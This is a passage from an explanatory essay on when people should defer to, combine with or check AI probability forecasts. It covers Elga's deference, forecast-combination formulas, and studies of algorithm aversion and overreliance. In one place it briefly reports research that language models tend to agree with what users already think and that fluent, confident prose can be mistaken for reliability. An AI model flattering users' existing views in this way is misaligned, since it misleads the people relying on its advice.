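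### Experts and gurus

Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, gives a precise account of how to do this. Full deference to an expert means that one's probability for an event, given that the expert's probability is x, is also x:

P(event | expert's probability is x) = x.

Elga says that someone who defers like this is trusting both the expert's information and the way she reasons from it. He treats his local weather forecaster as an expert in this sense, so if she gives rain a 60% chance, he does too. But suppose he has secretly been seeding the clouds, and she doesn't know. He should then adopt the probability she would give if she knew about the seeding. Elga calls an adviser whom one follows in this way a guru:

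P(event | guru's probabilities are P′) = P′(event | X),

where X is whatever the follower knows and the guru does not.

Suppose an AI forecaster gives a 20% chance that dockworkers will go on strike this month. A port manager has heard privately that the union has rented a hall for a strike headquarters. He estimates that unions do this in 60% of disputes that end in a strike and 20% of those that don't, so the news is three times as likely if a strike is coming. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by three gives odds of 3 to 4, which is a probability of 3/7, or about 43%.

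Counting cases gives the same result. Out of 100 disputes like this one, 20 end in a strike, and the union rents a hall in 12 of those. The other 80 end peacefully, and the union rents a hall in 16 of them. The union therefore rents a hall in 28 disputes, 12 of which end in a strike.

If the AI forecaster already knew about the hall, the manager should keep its 20%, because adjusting it would count the news twice. In an intermediate case, the system knew only that talks had broken down. Suppose that after a breakdown, even unions that end up settling rent a hall 40% of the time. The news is then only 1.5 times as likely before a strike as before a settlement, so the probability rises to about 27%. In *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* (2016), Lackey argues that people should neither always replace their reasons with an authority's nor always add the two together. No single rule works in the hall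 example because the right probability depends on what information the system has already used.

If a manager can't find out whether the system had used the news, and thinks it equally likely that it had and hadn't, his probability should be about 31%, halfway between 20% and 43%.

The same arithmetic gives the minister something to ask her analysts. To move from 12% to 30%, she would need evidence about three times likelier if war is coming than if it isn't. If the analysts have an intercept that strong, and the system could not have known of it, then 30% is a reasonable place to end up. If they have read the same newspapers as the system and drawn a gloomier conclusion, she should stay close to 12%. (They might still improve the forecast a little, if she knew how much weight to give them.)

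Elga thinks complete deference is rarely reasonable, even to a guru. If his forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, he would conclude that she was crazy. People also shouldn't be certain that they can pick good advisers.

### Letting the forecaster decide

Elga's equation is strict. It rules out full deference to a system whose forecasts of 75% come true only 70% of the time. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) proposes a looser test, which it compares to giving someone power of attorney. A person defers to an expert if, whatever decision she faced, she would rather have it made using the expert's probabilities than her own. The paper proves that this is equivalent to a condition it calls Total Trust. Roughly, if she learns that the expert's estimate of something is at least a certain level, her own estimate should be at least that high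 too.

*Local Trust*, a blog post based on the paper, gives the example of a weather forecaster, Alice. Before hearing from her, you think the chance of rain is 40%. If you learn only that her forecast is 75% or higher, you raise your probability to 75%. If you learn that it is exactly 75%, you raise yours to 70%, because you think she is slightly overconfident at that level. You would still rather let her decide than rely on your original 40%.

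A person can have good reason to hand a decision to a better forecaster and still do better by adjusting the forecast, as long as the correction is sound. Suppose Alice forecasts a 100% chance of rain on ten days, when it always rains, and 75% on fifty days, when it rains on 35. A ticket costs 72 cents and pays a dollar if it rains. If you relied on your own forecast of 40%, you would never buy one. If Alice decided for you, you would buy sixty tickets, win on 45 and make $1.80. If you saw her forecasts and corrected the 75% to 70%, you would buy only on the ten certain days and make $2.80.

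Passing the test also takes more than a good average score. Dorst and colleagues describe an expert whom you can expect to have a better Brier score than you but shouldn't trust with every decision. Their example can be put in terms of forecasts. Half of the expert's forecasts are 90%, and those events happen 80% of the time. The other half are 40%, and those events never happen. The expert's Brier score is 0.165, which is better than the 0.24 of someone who always says 40%, since lower scores are better. But suppose a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 85 cents. The expert would buy one at every 90% forecast and lose an average of five cents per ticket, while the person who always says 40% wouldn't buy any.

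This matters to overseers because leaderboards report average accuracy. If the minister would call up reservists at any risk above 10%, she needs to know how often events happen when the system puts their probability near 10%. A system with an excellent average score could still be badly wrong in that range. She could also reasonably defer to it on some questions and not others, just as people trust the weather service about rain but not about share prices.

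### Two forecasts of a treaty

Alexander strongly wanted to disagree with the 1% and 2.2% forecasts for a treaty between the United States and China, and he refused to accept them. He argued on Astral Codex Ten that there was plenty of evidence about how well such systems predict elections and wars in the next year, but much less about how well they predict long-term, society-wide or truly strange events. He added that AI experts had sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting the course of AI.

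This is Lange's domain exception, and it has some merit, since no system had a record on such treaties. The point about AI experts is weaker, because being right about how fast AI improves doesn't make someone good at predicting what two governments will sign. Alexander had also not raised this objection to the 7% forecast about colds, although that question ran to 2040 and no system could have a record of forecasting that far ahead.

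Elga argues that to decide whether you have a good reason to reject an adviser's answer, you should ask how likely the adviser was to be right, setting aside your own reasoning about the disputed question. You can still consider the circumstances of the disagreement. If you calculate each person's share of a modest restaurant bill as $28 and your friend calculates it as $280, you can favour your own answer, because you would have said beforehand that an answer that absurd was probably a slip. But the disagreement itself doesn't prove that the other person is a poor judge. Someone who treated it as proof over many horse races would become sure that he was a better judge than his friend without ever learning which horses had won.

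Alexander's reply is a reason rather than an excuse if he would have said, before seeing the answer, that these systems couldn't forecast such treaties, and if he would have dismissed a forecast of 60% just as readily. He can't be certain that he would have, but he could have tested himself by writing down in advance which questions he trusted the systems on.

Even a good reason to distrust the forecast wouldn't support a higher one, because a system outside its range could be too optimistic or too pessimistic. To get from 2.2% to 10%, Alexander would need evidence that the systems lacked and that was about five times as likely if the treaty was coming as if it wasn't. Starting from 1%, the evidence would have to be 11 times as likely. He offered no such evidence. He also didn't need to reject the forecasts to keep funding the work, since a 2% chance of a treaty may be worth a lot of money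 to someone who thinks the treaty would prevent a catastrophe.

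## Can a less accurate person still improve an AI forecast?

If the minister's analysts have read the same newspapers as the AI forecaster, their 30% gives her little reason to abandon its 12%. She might still do better by raising the 12% slightly, because when two forecasters make different mistakes, some of their errors can cancel out, even if one forecaster is clearly less accurate. A person and a machine are complementary if they are more accurate together than the better of the two is alone. This depends on how much less accurate the person is and how often the two make the same mistakes.

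### The best weight for the weaker forecaster

Suppose an AI forecast of airline passenger numbers is 10,000 too high and a person's forecast is 15,000 too low. A blend that gives the person's forecast 40% of the weight would be exactly right. If the person's forecast were 15,000 too high instead, every blend would be worse than the AI forecast alone.

In 1969, J. M. Bates and the economist Clive Granger worked out the best weight to give each of two forecasts when combining them. Their paper, *The Combination of Forecasts* (reissued online in 2010), showed that combining two sets of airline passenger forecasts could give a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

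Let s_A be the typical size of the AI's errors and s_H the typical size of the human's, both measured as standard deviations. Let r be the error correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far the two err on the same questions and in the same direction. Assume that neither forecaster is biased, so each one's errors average out to zero. If the human gets a weight of w and the AI gets the rest, the blend's mean squared error is

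(1 − w)²s_A² + w²s_H² + 2w(1 − w)r·s_A·s_H.

Now start with the AI alone and give the human a very small weight. The first term falls by about 2w·s_A² and the third rises by about 2w·r·s_A·s_H. The second term hardly matters, because the square of a very small weight is tiny. The human therefore helps if r·s_H is less than s_A, or in other words if

r < s_A/s_H.

The error is lowest where its slope is zero, which gives the best weight on the human:

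w = (s_A² − r·s_A·s_H) / (s_A² + s_H² − 2r·s_A·s_H).

If an AI has a typical error of 1 and a person has a typical error of 1.5, the person can improve the forecast when r is below 0.67. At r = 0.3, the formula gives her 0.55/2.35, or 23% of the weight, and the blend's error variance is 13% lower than the AI's. A simple average would give her too much weight, and its error variance would be about 4% higher than the AI's.

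With these figures, the minister would move from 12% to about 16%. But if her analysts and the system rely on the same reports, r might be 0.8. The formula then gives the analysts a weight of −24%, so giving them any positive weight makes the forecast worse. Applying the negative weight would move the minister away from the analysts' forecast, to about 8%. If both forecasters make the same mistake and the analysts make it more strongly, the gap between them shows which way the AI is wrong. Few ministers would want to explain this adjustment to their analysts, and it would make the forecast worse if the estimate of r was too high.

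The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves. In the table below, the person's typical error stays fixed at 1.5 and the error correlation at 0.3.

| AI's typical error | Person helps if r is below | Person's best weight | Fall in error variance compared with the AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 50% | 35% |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 23% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 11% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1% | 0.1% |

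In the last row, the person is still right about some things the AI gets wrong, but her forecasts contain so much other error that the best blend gives them almost no weight.

In practice, r would probably change too. If better search removes mistakes only the AI was making, its remaining errors are mostly ones people also make, so r rises while the limit on it falls. If the AI instead corrects mistakes it shares with people, the person stays useful for longer.

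### How would the minister find the weight?

The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that a blend of two unbiased forecasts, with the best weights, never has a higher error variance than the better forecast alone, as long as the forecasts' error variances stay the same over time. AI forecasters change too often to fit that last condition well.

The minister would also have to estimate the weight from past forecasts, which is difficult with probabilities because she never learns the true chance of a war, only whether one happened. Suppose the system's probabilities typically miss the true chance by 10 percentage points and the analysts' by 15, with r at 0.3 as before. For events with a true chance of 30%, the system's expected Brier score is 0.21 + 0.01, or 0.22. Forecasters can reduce only the 0.01. The best blend cuts it by 13%, which lowers the total score by only 0.6%, to about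 0.2187.

Measuring errors against outcomes also makes them look much more alike than they are, because the same surprises affect both forecasters. In this example, the errors would have a correlation of about 0.95. The limit measured the same way is about 0.97, so the analysts' forecast should still get 23% of the weight.

The ministry would estimate the weight by checking how strongly past outcomes tended to fall on the analysts' side of the system's forecast. With these numbers, for a weight of 23% to be twice its standard error, the ministry would need nearly 700 resolved questions, which would take more than a century at five questions a year.

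She could give the analysts a small weight without estimating the best one. In the worked example, a 10% weight would capture about two thirds of the possible gain if r is 0.3, but it would raise the error variance by about 5% if r is 0.8. She should therefore include the analysts only if she has some reason to think their mistakes differ from the system's, such as their access to different information.

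### Pooling people with the best model

In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested whether people can improve a model's forecasts when they have no information of their own. They ran a prediction tournament on 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. Language models and 346 managers compared projects in pairs and predicted which would raise more, while three investors with MBAs each ranked all 30. The models, managers and investors all worked from the same standardised summaries.

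The researchers then compared each predicted ranking with the final one using rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.74, and the best human, one of the investors, scored 0.45. Pooling their rankings gave 0.67, worse than the model alone. Combining Gemini with another strong model gave 0.77, but with only 30 projects that gain could easily be luck.

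Under the formula, equal pooling can hurt even when a smaller weight would help, so the 0.67 doesn't prove that the investor had nothing to add. If the pooling was close to a plain average, a rough calculation from the 0.67 gives a correlation of about 0.58 between the investor's ranking and Gemini's. Even the best weight, chosen with hindsight, would then have raised the score only from 0.740 to about 0.741, because the investor's ranking mostly repeated what the model had already found, with more noise.

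Csaszar and colleagues use the term "augmentation trap" for cases where a company adds human judgment to a more accurate machine forecast and makes the forecast worse. They limit the warning to tasks with standardised information, and say people may add more where they know things the model doesn't or where the outcome depends on their own actions.

The results also show that people with low average accuracy can still have a useful skill. The managers' combined ranking scored only 0.19, but its top five projects raised 85% as much money as the five most successful ones. The best investor's top five raised 50% as much. The managers made most of their mistakes among mediocre projects, where mistakes cost an investor little. Several models matched or beat the managers at picking the top five too, but someone who compared only the overall rankings would have discarded the better of the two human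 sources.

### When the weaker source did help

Prediction markets give a more favourable example. Alur and colleagues compared their AI forecaster with market prices on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets. The market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.111 against the AI's 0.126. A blend that gave the AI a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone.

These scores imply a correlation of about 0.82 between the AI's errors and the market's, measured against outcomes. The AI could have helped at any correlation below about 0.94. The researchers asked about each of 322 markets on five different dates, so the sample is smaller than it looks.

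On 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, the AI forecast better than the market, scoring 0.075 against 0.097. This is closer to the minister's position, since the market price mostly reflects human judgment. Adding the market price to the AI's forecast made it slightly worse, at 0.079. The estimated weight for the market was 14%, but with so few questions the plausible range ran from zero to 58%. The researchers scored each question using weights estimated from the other questions, and a poorly estimated weight can easily reduce accuracy by more than the second forecaster improves it. The result therefore doesn't show that the market had nothing to contribute.

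The AI was also less accurate in a much larger study, *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026). The study asked four fairly small language models for probabilities on 4,974 resolved questions that already had a forecast from a market, a crowd or a statistical model. The models had no web search and did not see the existing forecasts. The best model's Brier score was about 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts. Even so, a blend of AI and existing forecasts, with weights learned from earlier questions, beat the existing forecasts by 3.35% (95% interval 1.8% to 4.9%).

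The models helped most where few people had taken part. They received about 20% of the weight on average in the quarter of market and crowd questions with the least participation, and 3% in the quarter with the most. On Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, the gain was close to zero. Prices in a busy market probably already reflect most of the information a language model has. By the same logic, a person should find it harder to add to a system that has read two hundred sources than to one that has read five.

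Tiwari and colleagues also repeated the test after showing the models the existing forecast. The models' own accuracy improved, but the amount by which they could improve the blend's Brier score fell by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. Their forecasts had moved closer to the one they had seen, so they contained less new information. If people react similarly, the minister should have her analysts write down their own probability before they see the system's.

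When the researchers tried the method on 1,173 later questions, the improvement was about the same size, but its interval included zero, so the evidence for a gain was weaker. The test also provides no direct evidence about people. An analyst's mistakes may differ more from an AI's than two AIs' mistakes differ from each other, which would help her improve the AI's forecast. But she may also be much less or much more than 25% worse than the AI.

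The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of medical professionals and AI models were more accurate than groups of either kind alone, because people and machines made systematically different errors. A written case gives everyone the same facts, so people can contribute even when they have no information that the AI lacks.

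Results are more mixed for predicting whether scientific findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) let people trade alongside software agents trained on 402 earlier repeat studies. Markets with both people and agents mostly matched or beat markets with only agents, but not in marketing or education. Each field had only five test studies, so one or two lucky guesses could change that pattern.

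### Leaving the weight to the person

A formula can give the analysts' forecasts no weight when they add nothing. In most workplaces, though, a person sees the AI's forecast and decides what to do with it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems tested.

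The differences here are in standard deviations, so that tasks with different scores can be compared. People with AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong. If they are right, the minister's analysts would be less likely to notice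 the AI's errors when it forecasts more accurately than they do, and they would need to notice those errors to improve its forecasts.

The losses don't show that the weaker people knew nothing useful. The hotel-review readers had hardly any skill to offer, since they scored 55% on a yes-or-no task, but people in other experiments may have known something and used it on the wrong cases. The comparison is also slightly harsh, because the researchers picked the better of the person and the AI after seeing the results, and the better one will sometimes have been lucky.

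More capable AI hasn't removed the problem. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated the work in *AutoAnalysis* with 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Results varied widely, and combinations tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. The update also covers many kinds of work besides forecasting.

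The best-known forecasting experiment seems more encouraging. In *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025), 991 people forecast six numbers about five weeks ahead, including the dollar's price in roubles and the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4-Turbo that was told to reason like a superforecaster. Others had a deliberately poor version that was told to be overconfident and ignore base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no forecasts. People with either GPT-4-Turbo assistant were 24 to 28% more accurate than the control group.

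When the researchers asked the poor assistant directly, its forecast of sea arrivals was 471% too high, while the better assistant's was 20% too high. People with the poor assistant must have ignored or corrected some of its numbers, and may have gained from talking the questions through. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, distorted the comparison. Without that question, the better assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%.

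But the experiment compared people with a good assistant to people with a weak one. It didn't compare the people with the assistant working alone, so it shows that AI can improve human forecasts but not whether people can improve the AI's. In an earlier version of the paper, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) warned that any human contribution might be temporary. They cited chess, where they estimated that people could usefully add to a computer's play from about 1994 to 2004. Forecasting systems have improved greatly since the researchers collected their data in November 2023.

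A small pilot, *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), did compare all the arrangements. Ming recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, to forecast real Polymarket questions. They worked in teams of three, some with a language model and some without, but each person gave an individual forecast. Ming then grouped the people with AI by three styles of using it.

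| Forecasters | Number of people | Brier score × 100 (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the AI to confirm their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 3.8 |
| The best two AI models alone | – | 4.6 |
| Market price | – | 3.5 |

Ming writes that the best group "matched or exceeded" the market, but the group's average error was slightly higher than the market's, at 3.8 against 3.5. The group did score better than every model in the study, which would be complementarity if the result held up. But the group was nine people, some of whom may have worked in the same team, and each team answered only ten of the 30 questions that the models answered. An easier set of ten could explain the difference.

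Only nine people used AI to confirm a guess, and they did worse than they would have by answering 50% to everything, which scores 25. It's odd that people who mostly adopted the AI's answer scored 10.4, worse than the 7.1 that even the weakest model scored alone. They must have changed its answers more than the label suggests, or asked for them in a way that made the answers worse.

When people are sorted by style after the event, it is easy to find one group that did very well. The average score for all 42 people with AI was about 13.6, slightly better than the 14.7 for people without AI but far worse than the four models' average of 5.5 on their own. A minister who had given every analyst access to the AI and averaged the results would have got a forecast much closer to her old one than to the models'.

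The nine best forecasters had scored higher than the others on tests of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing things from another person's point of view. Ming is preparing a larger study that will try to assign people to a way of working, which could show whether the style improves forecasts or good forecasters just tend to choose it.

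## Do people give AI forecasts too little weight or too much?

People usually adjust their own forecasts less than halfway towards a machine's, even when the machine is clearly more accurate. But they also follow machines that are wrong, and some of the best-known experiments seem to contradict one another. Four differences between the experiments explain much of the conflict: whether people had seen the machine make mistakes, how expert they were, whether they could change its answer and what kind of question they were asked.

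### How far people move

In the standard experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees some advice and then makes a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance that she moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Someone who first forecasts 40, sees advice of 20 and revises to 30 has moved halfway to the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it fully.

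Whether a person gives advice too little or too much weight depends on the best weight for that person and that adviser. If the advice comes from a random member of the same group, it is usually best to move halfway from one's own estimate to the advice, which is a weight of 0.5. If the advice is the average of hundreds of people's estimates, it is best to move almost all the way. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested both cases in *Algorithm appreciation*. People gave a random person's advice a weight of 0.24, when 0.5 would have been best. They gave an algorithm that averaged 314 people's estimates a weight of 0.34, when nearly 1 would have been best. They gave the algorithm more weight than the person, but fell further short of the best weight for it.

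Suppose one of the minister's analysts starts at 30% and gives the system's 12% a weight of 0.4, a fairly typical weight in these experiments. She ends at about 23%, while the best blend in the earlier example was about 16%. With the same error sizes and correlation as in that example, the error variance of her revised forecasts would be about 19% higher than the system's, but only about half that of her original forecasts. Her forecasts improve a lot even though she gives the system too little weight, but the ministry would do better to use the system's number directly.

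### One piece of advice, two labels

To find out whether people mind that advice comes from a machine, Logg and colleagues gave everyone the same advice and changed only the label. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. People gave it a weight of 0.45 when the label said it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it said other people. For forecasts of songs' places in the pop charts, the weights were 0.37 and 0.21. (Both labels were true, because the algorithm simply averaged people's estimates.)

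This tendency to give the same advice more weight when it is said to come from a machine is called algorithm appreciation. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of a similar experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give human advice 14 percentage points more weight than machine advice, but people gave it 12 points less.

People varied widely around these averages. In the photograph experiment, the weights they gave the algorithm had a standard deviation of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Weights spread evenly over the scale would have a smaller standard deviation, so many people must have barely changed their estimates while many others adopted most of the advice.

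People are less keen on a machine when the alternative is their own judgment. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues let people choose whose estimate would determine their bonus. When choosing between an algorithm and another participant, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent dislike of machines may therefore be attachment to one's own opinion.

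### After the first mistake

None of these people had seen the algorithm get anything wrong. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested what happens when people see an algorithm make mistakes. In their first experiment, 361 people predicted how well MBA students had done, as a percentile of the class. Before the paid round, some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay.

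People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't. Across five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's and the human's results saw the model do better, yet even they chose it less often than people who had never seen its results. Seeing the model's errors lowered confidence in the model in every experiment that tested this, while seeing the human's larger errors lowered confidence in the human in only one.

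The model's mistakes were easy to notice. On average, its forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles. If the students' percentiles were evenly spread, someone who always answered 50 would be off by about 25. People had good reason to be disappointed in the model, but their own forecasts were worse, off by about 27. In a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers, the model was off by about four places out of 50 and people by more than eight. Even then, watching the model perform made people less likely to choose it.

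A good AI forecaster will also seem to make mistakes. If the minister's system is perfectly calibrated, about one in eight of the events it gives a 12% chance will happen, and her analysts will remember those.

The effect may depend on how researchers measure it. Harvey and De Baets (2025) note in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts* that studies have found the opposite pattern when people extend a series of past values, such as monthly sales. They suggest this may be because those studies measured how far people moved towards advice, while the others made people choose between two forecasters.

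### A small power to adjust

People are much more willing to use an imperfect model if they can change its forecasts. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) told 288 people that a model's forecasts of students' maths results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When people couldn't change the forecasts, 32% chose to use the model, compared with 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles.

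How much people could adjust the model's forecasts had little effect on whether they chose to use it. In another experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts, 71% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 68% when they could move it by only two. Two percentiles is small compared with the model's average error of 17.5.

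The minister could limit her analysts' adjustments in this way. If the true chance of war is 12%, letting them raise the forecast from 12% to 14% adds only 0.0004 to the expected Brier score, about an eightieth of what raising it to 30% would add. But such a tight limit would also keep out real information. An analyst with an intercepted message that justified 30% could raise the forecast only to 14%, the same as an analyst with a hunch.

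Letting people change a model's forecasts more freely can waste the benefit of using it. In the airline task, Dietvorst and colleagues let some people change 10 of the model's 20 forecasts by any amount. This raised the share who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but these people were, as a group, no more accurate than those who could change nothing. Some who chose the model overrode it so heavily that they lost much of the benefit, and those who rejected the model did especially badly.

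Another group in the maths experiment saw each of the model's forecasts before giving their own and could use it however they liked. Their forecasts were about 8 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with about 19 for people who didn't see the model's. That is roughly the result we would expect if they had given the model a weight of 0.56, which is higher than the weights in Logg and colleagues' experiments, where people gave their own estimate first. The experiments differ in other ways, but this suggests that having analysts write down a probability before they see the system's may make them cling to their first number.

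### Professionals and skilled forecasters

Logg and colleagues also compared 70 national security professionals, most of them US government employees or contractors, with 301 members of the public. Lay people again gave more weight to advice labeled "algorithm". The professionals gave little weight to any advice, human or machine. When the advice was labeled "algorithm", the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's.

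The loss of accuracy rests on three forecasts, too few to show how much the professionals would usually lose by ignoring the advice. The advice gave a 20% chance that Tesla would reach a sales target, which it narrowly missed. It gave 12% to sanctions over a cyber attack and 54% to Britain formally starting to leave the European Union by mid-2017, and both happened. Its average Brier score was 0.34, worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Still, the advice came from a crowd of forecasters, so the professionals should normally have given it more weight than they did.

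IARPA, a US government agency that funds intelligence research, ran a competition for systems that combine human and machine forecasts of world events. In a larger test, *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) studied one of these systems over eight months. Some volunteers saw a statistical model's forecasts on questions such as the exchange rate of the South Korean won, and others did not. The researchers had no record of what each person believed before seeing the model's forecasts, so they estimated it from the group that never saw them. On average, people gave the models a weight of only 0.14.

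The low weight may not show strong aversion, because these models were only about as accurate as the people. In theory, two equally accurate forecasters should still get equal weight. But when Abeliuk and colleagues simulated heavier use of the models, people lost more accuracy on questions where the models did poorly than they gained on questions where the models did well. This could happen if the models' worst misses were bigger than people's. A low weight was therefore sensible for those models, but giving the same weight to an AI forecaster that is better than its users would make their forecasts less accurate.

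In this tournament, the more skilled forecasters gave the models about twice as much weight as the less skilled ones did, and they were better at telling when a model would help. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that professionals were stubborn, but Logg and colleagues selected experts by occupation, while Abeliuk and colleagues ranked people by their accuracy on other questions. A minister choosing people to work with the system should probably care more about their forecasting scores than their years of service.

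People's stated preferences about machine advice may also poorly predict how they use it. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people forecasting world events said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but the source made no difference to how persuasive the advice was. Its persuasiveness depended on how far it was from their first forecast and how confident the adviser was compared with them. This conflicts with Logg and colleagues' finding that labels matter. The difference in subject doesn't fully explain the conflict, because Logg's lay participants also forecast political events.

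An organisation can avoid the problem by setting the weights itself. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes a system that weighted human and machine forecasts by how similar they were and how accurate each method had been. The system was more accurate than people alone.

### When the advice is wrong

Most of this research looks for ways to make people use algorithms more. Daschner and Obermaier point out in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?* that this research has largely ignored the risk of people using bad advice.

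In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured how often people gave AI advice too much weight and how often too little. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. Each person had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. An AI or a human analyst then offered an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and the person could switch to it. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer (automation bias) 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets failed to follow correct AI advice (algorithm aversion) in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%.

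The first pair of figures includes rounds where the AI was right. When it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and accuracy in practice rounds. But the researchers surveyed the public in 2022, before ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025, so the gap could reflect three years of experience with AI as well as military training.

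The aversion figures are doubtful because Kahn and colleagues seem to have counted as aversion many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and so had no reason to switch. They write that they included only rounds where the AI contradicted the person. But 236 cadets played five easier rounds each, with AI advice in four ninths of them, which makes about 524 rounds with advice. The analysis includes 516, and the AI can't have contradicted almost every answer. The study therefore doesn't show that people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

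Cadets paid attention to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5% of rounds when they read that it had been through extensive testing, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made almost no difference to them. Neither factor changed the public's behaviour much.

### Managers who asked ChatGPT

A chatbot gives arguments as well as a number. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) tested how this affects nearly 300 managers and executives in *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*. The managers saw a chart of the chipmaker Nvidia's recent share price, and each privately forecast the price one month ahead (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Half then asked ChatGPT questions, and the other half talked to one another. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their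 new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

All of these forecasts were about one company's share price over one month. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply, the same optimism would have looked like skill. The increase in confidence is better evidence of a problem, because share prices are very hard to predict a month ahead. The result also doesn't show that the managers gave ChatGPT too much weight. They may have given it a reasonable weight for a source whose track record they didn't know, and received bad advice. To tell which happened, we would need to know what ChatGPT told each manager.

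People may be especially likely to rely too much on language models. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that fluent prose, a confident tone and citations can make users mistake polish for reliability, and that models tend to agree with what users already think. The weight of advice can't capture the effect of that agreement. If a manager expects a price of 150 and the chatbot gives the same figure, the formula divides by zero, even though she may have become much more confident in her estimate.

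A model's usefulness also depends on the task, and users may not know in advance which tasks it will do badly. Fortune (2023) reported on an experiment with more than 750 consultants, in which those using GPT-4 did 40% better on a creative product task but 23% worse on a business analysis. Models have improved greatly since then, but AI forecasters are still better at some kinds of question than others.

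### Two readers of the same forecast

The evidence is strongest for the effects of seeing an algorithm make errors and having some control over its forecasts, because Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned people to those conditions. The evidence on expertise is weaker because national security professionals and cadets differ from the public in age, sex and much else, so expertise may not be why they revise their forecasts less. The effect of the kind of question is the least certain because the evidence comes mostly from comparing separate experiments.

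Even so, almost all the conditions that lead people to give a machine too little weight apply to the minister's analysts. They are professionals with forecasts of their own, they will see the system make mistakes, and it threatens to replace their judgment. The minister may be more like the managers who asked ChatGPT, because she has no forecast of her own to defend and gets several pages of fluent argument with the number. Her analysts could therefore give the 12% too little weight while she gives it too much.

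## What happens when people are asked to check a more accurate machine?

The defence minister could keep the system's 12% as her official forecast and ask her analysts to check it. Many organisations use AI this way, and some laws require it. The analysts can fail by approving a wrong forecast or by changing a right one. As the system becomes more accurate, they have fewer wrong forecasts to catch and more right ones that they could mistakenly change.

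### Errors that get past the checker

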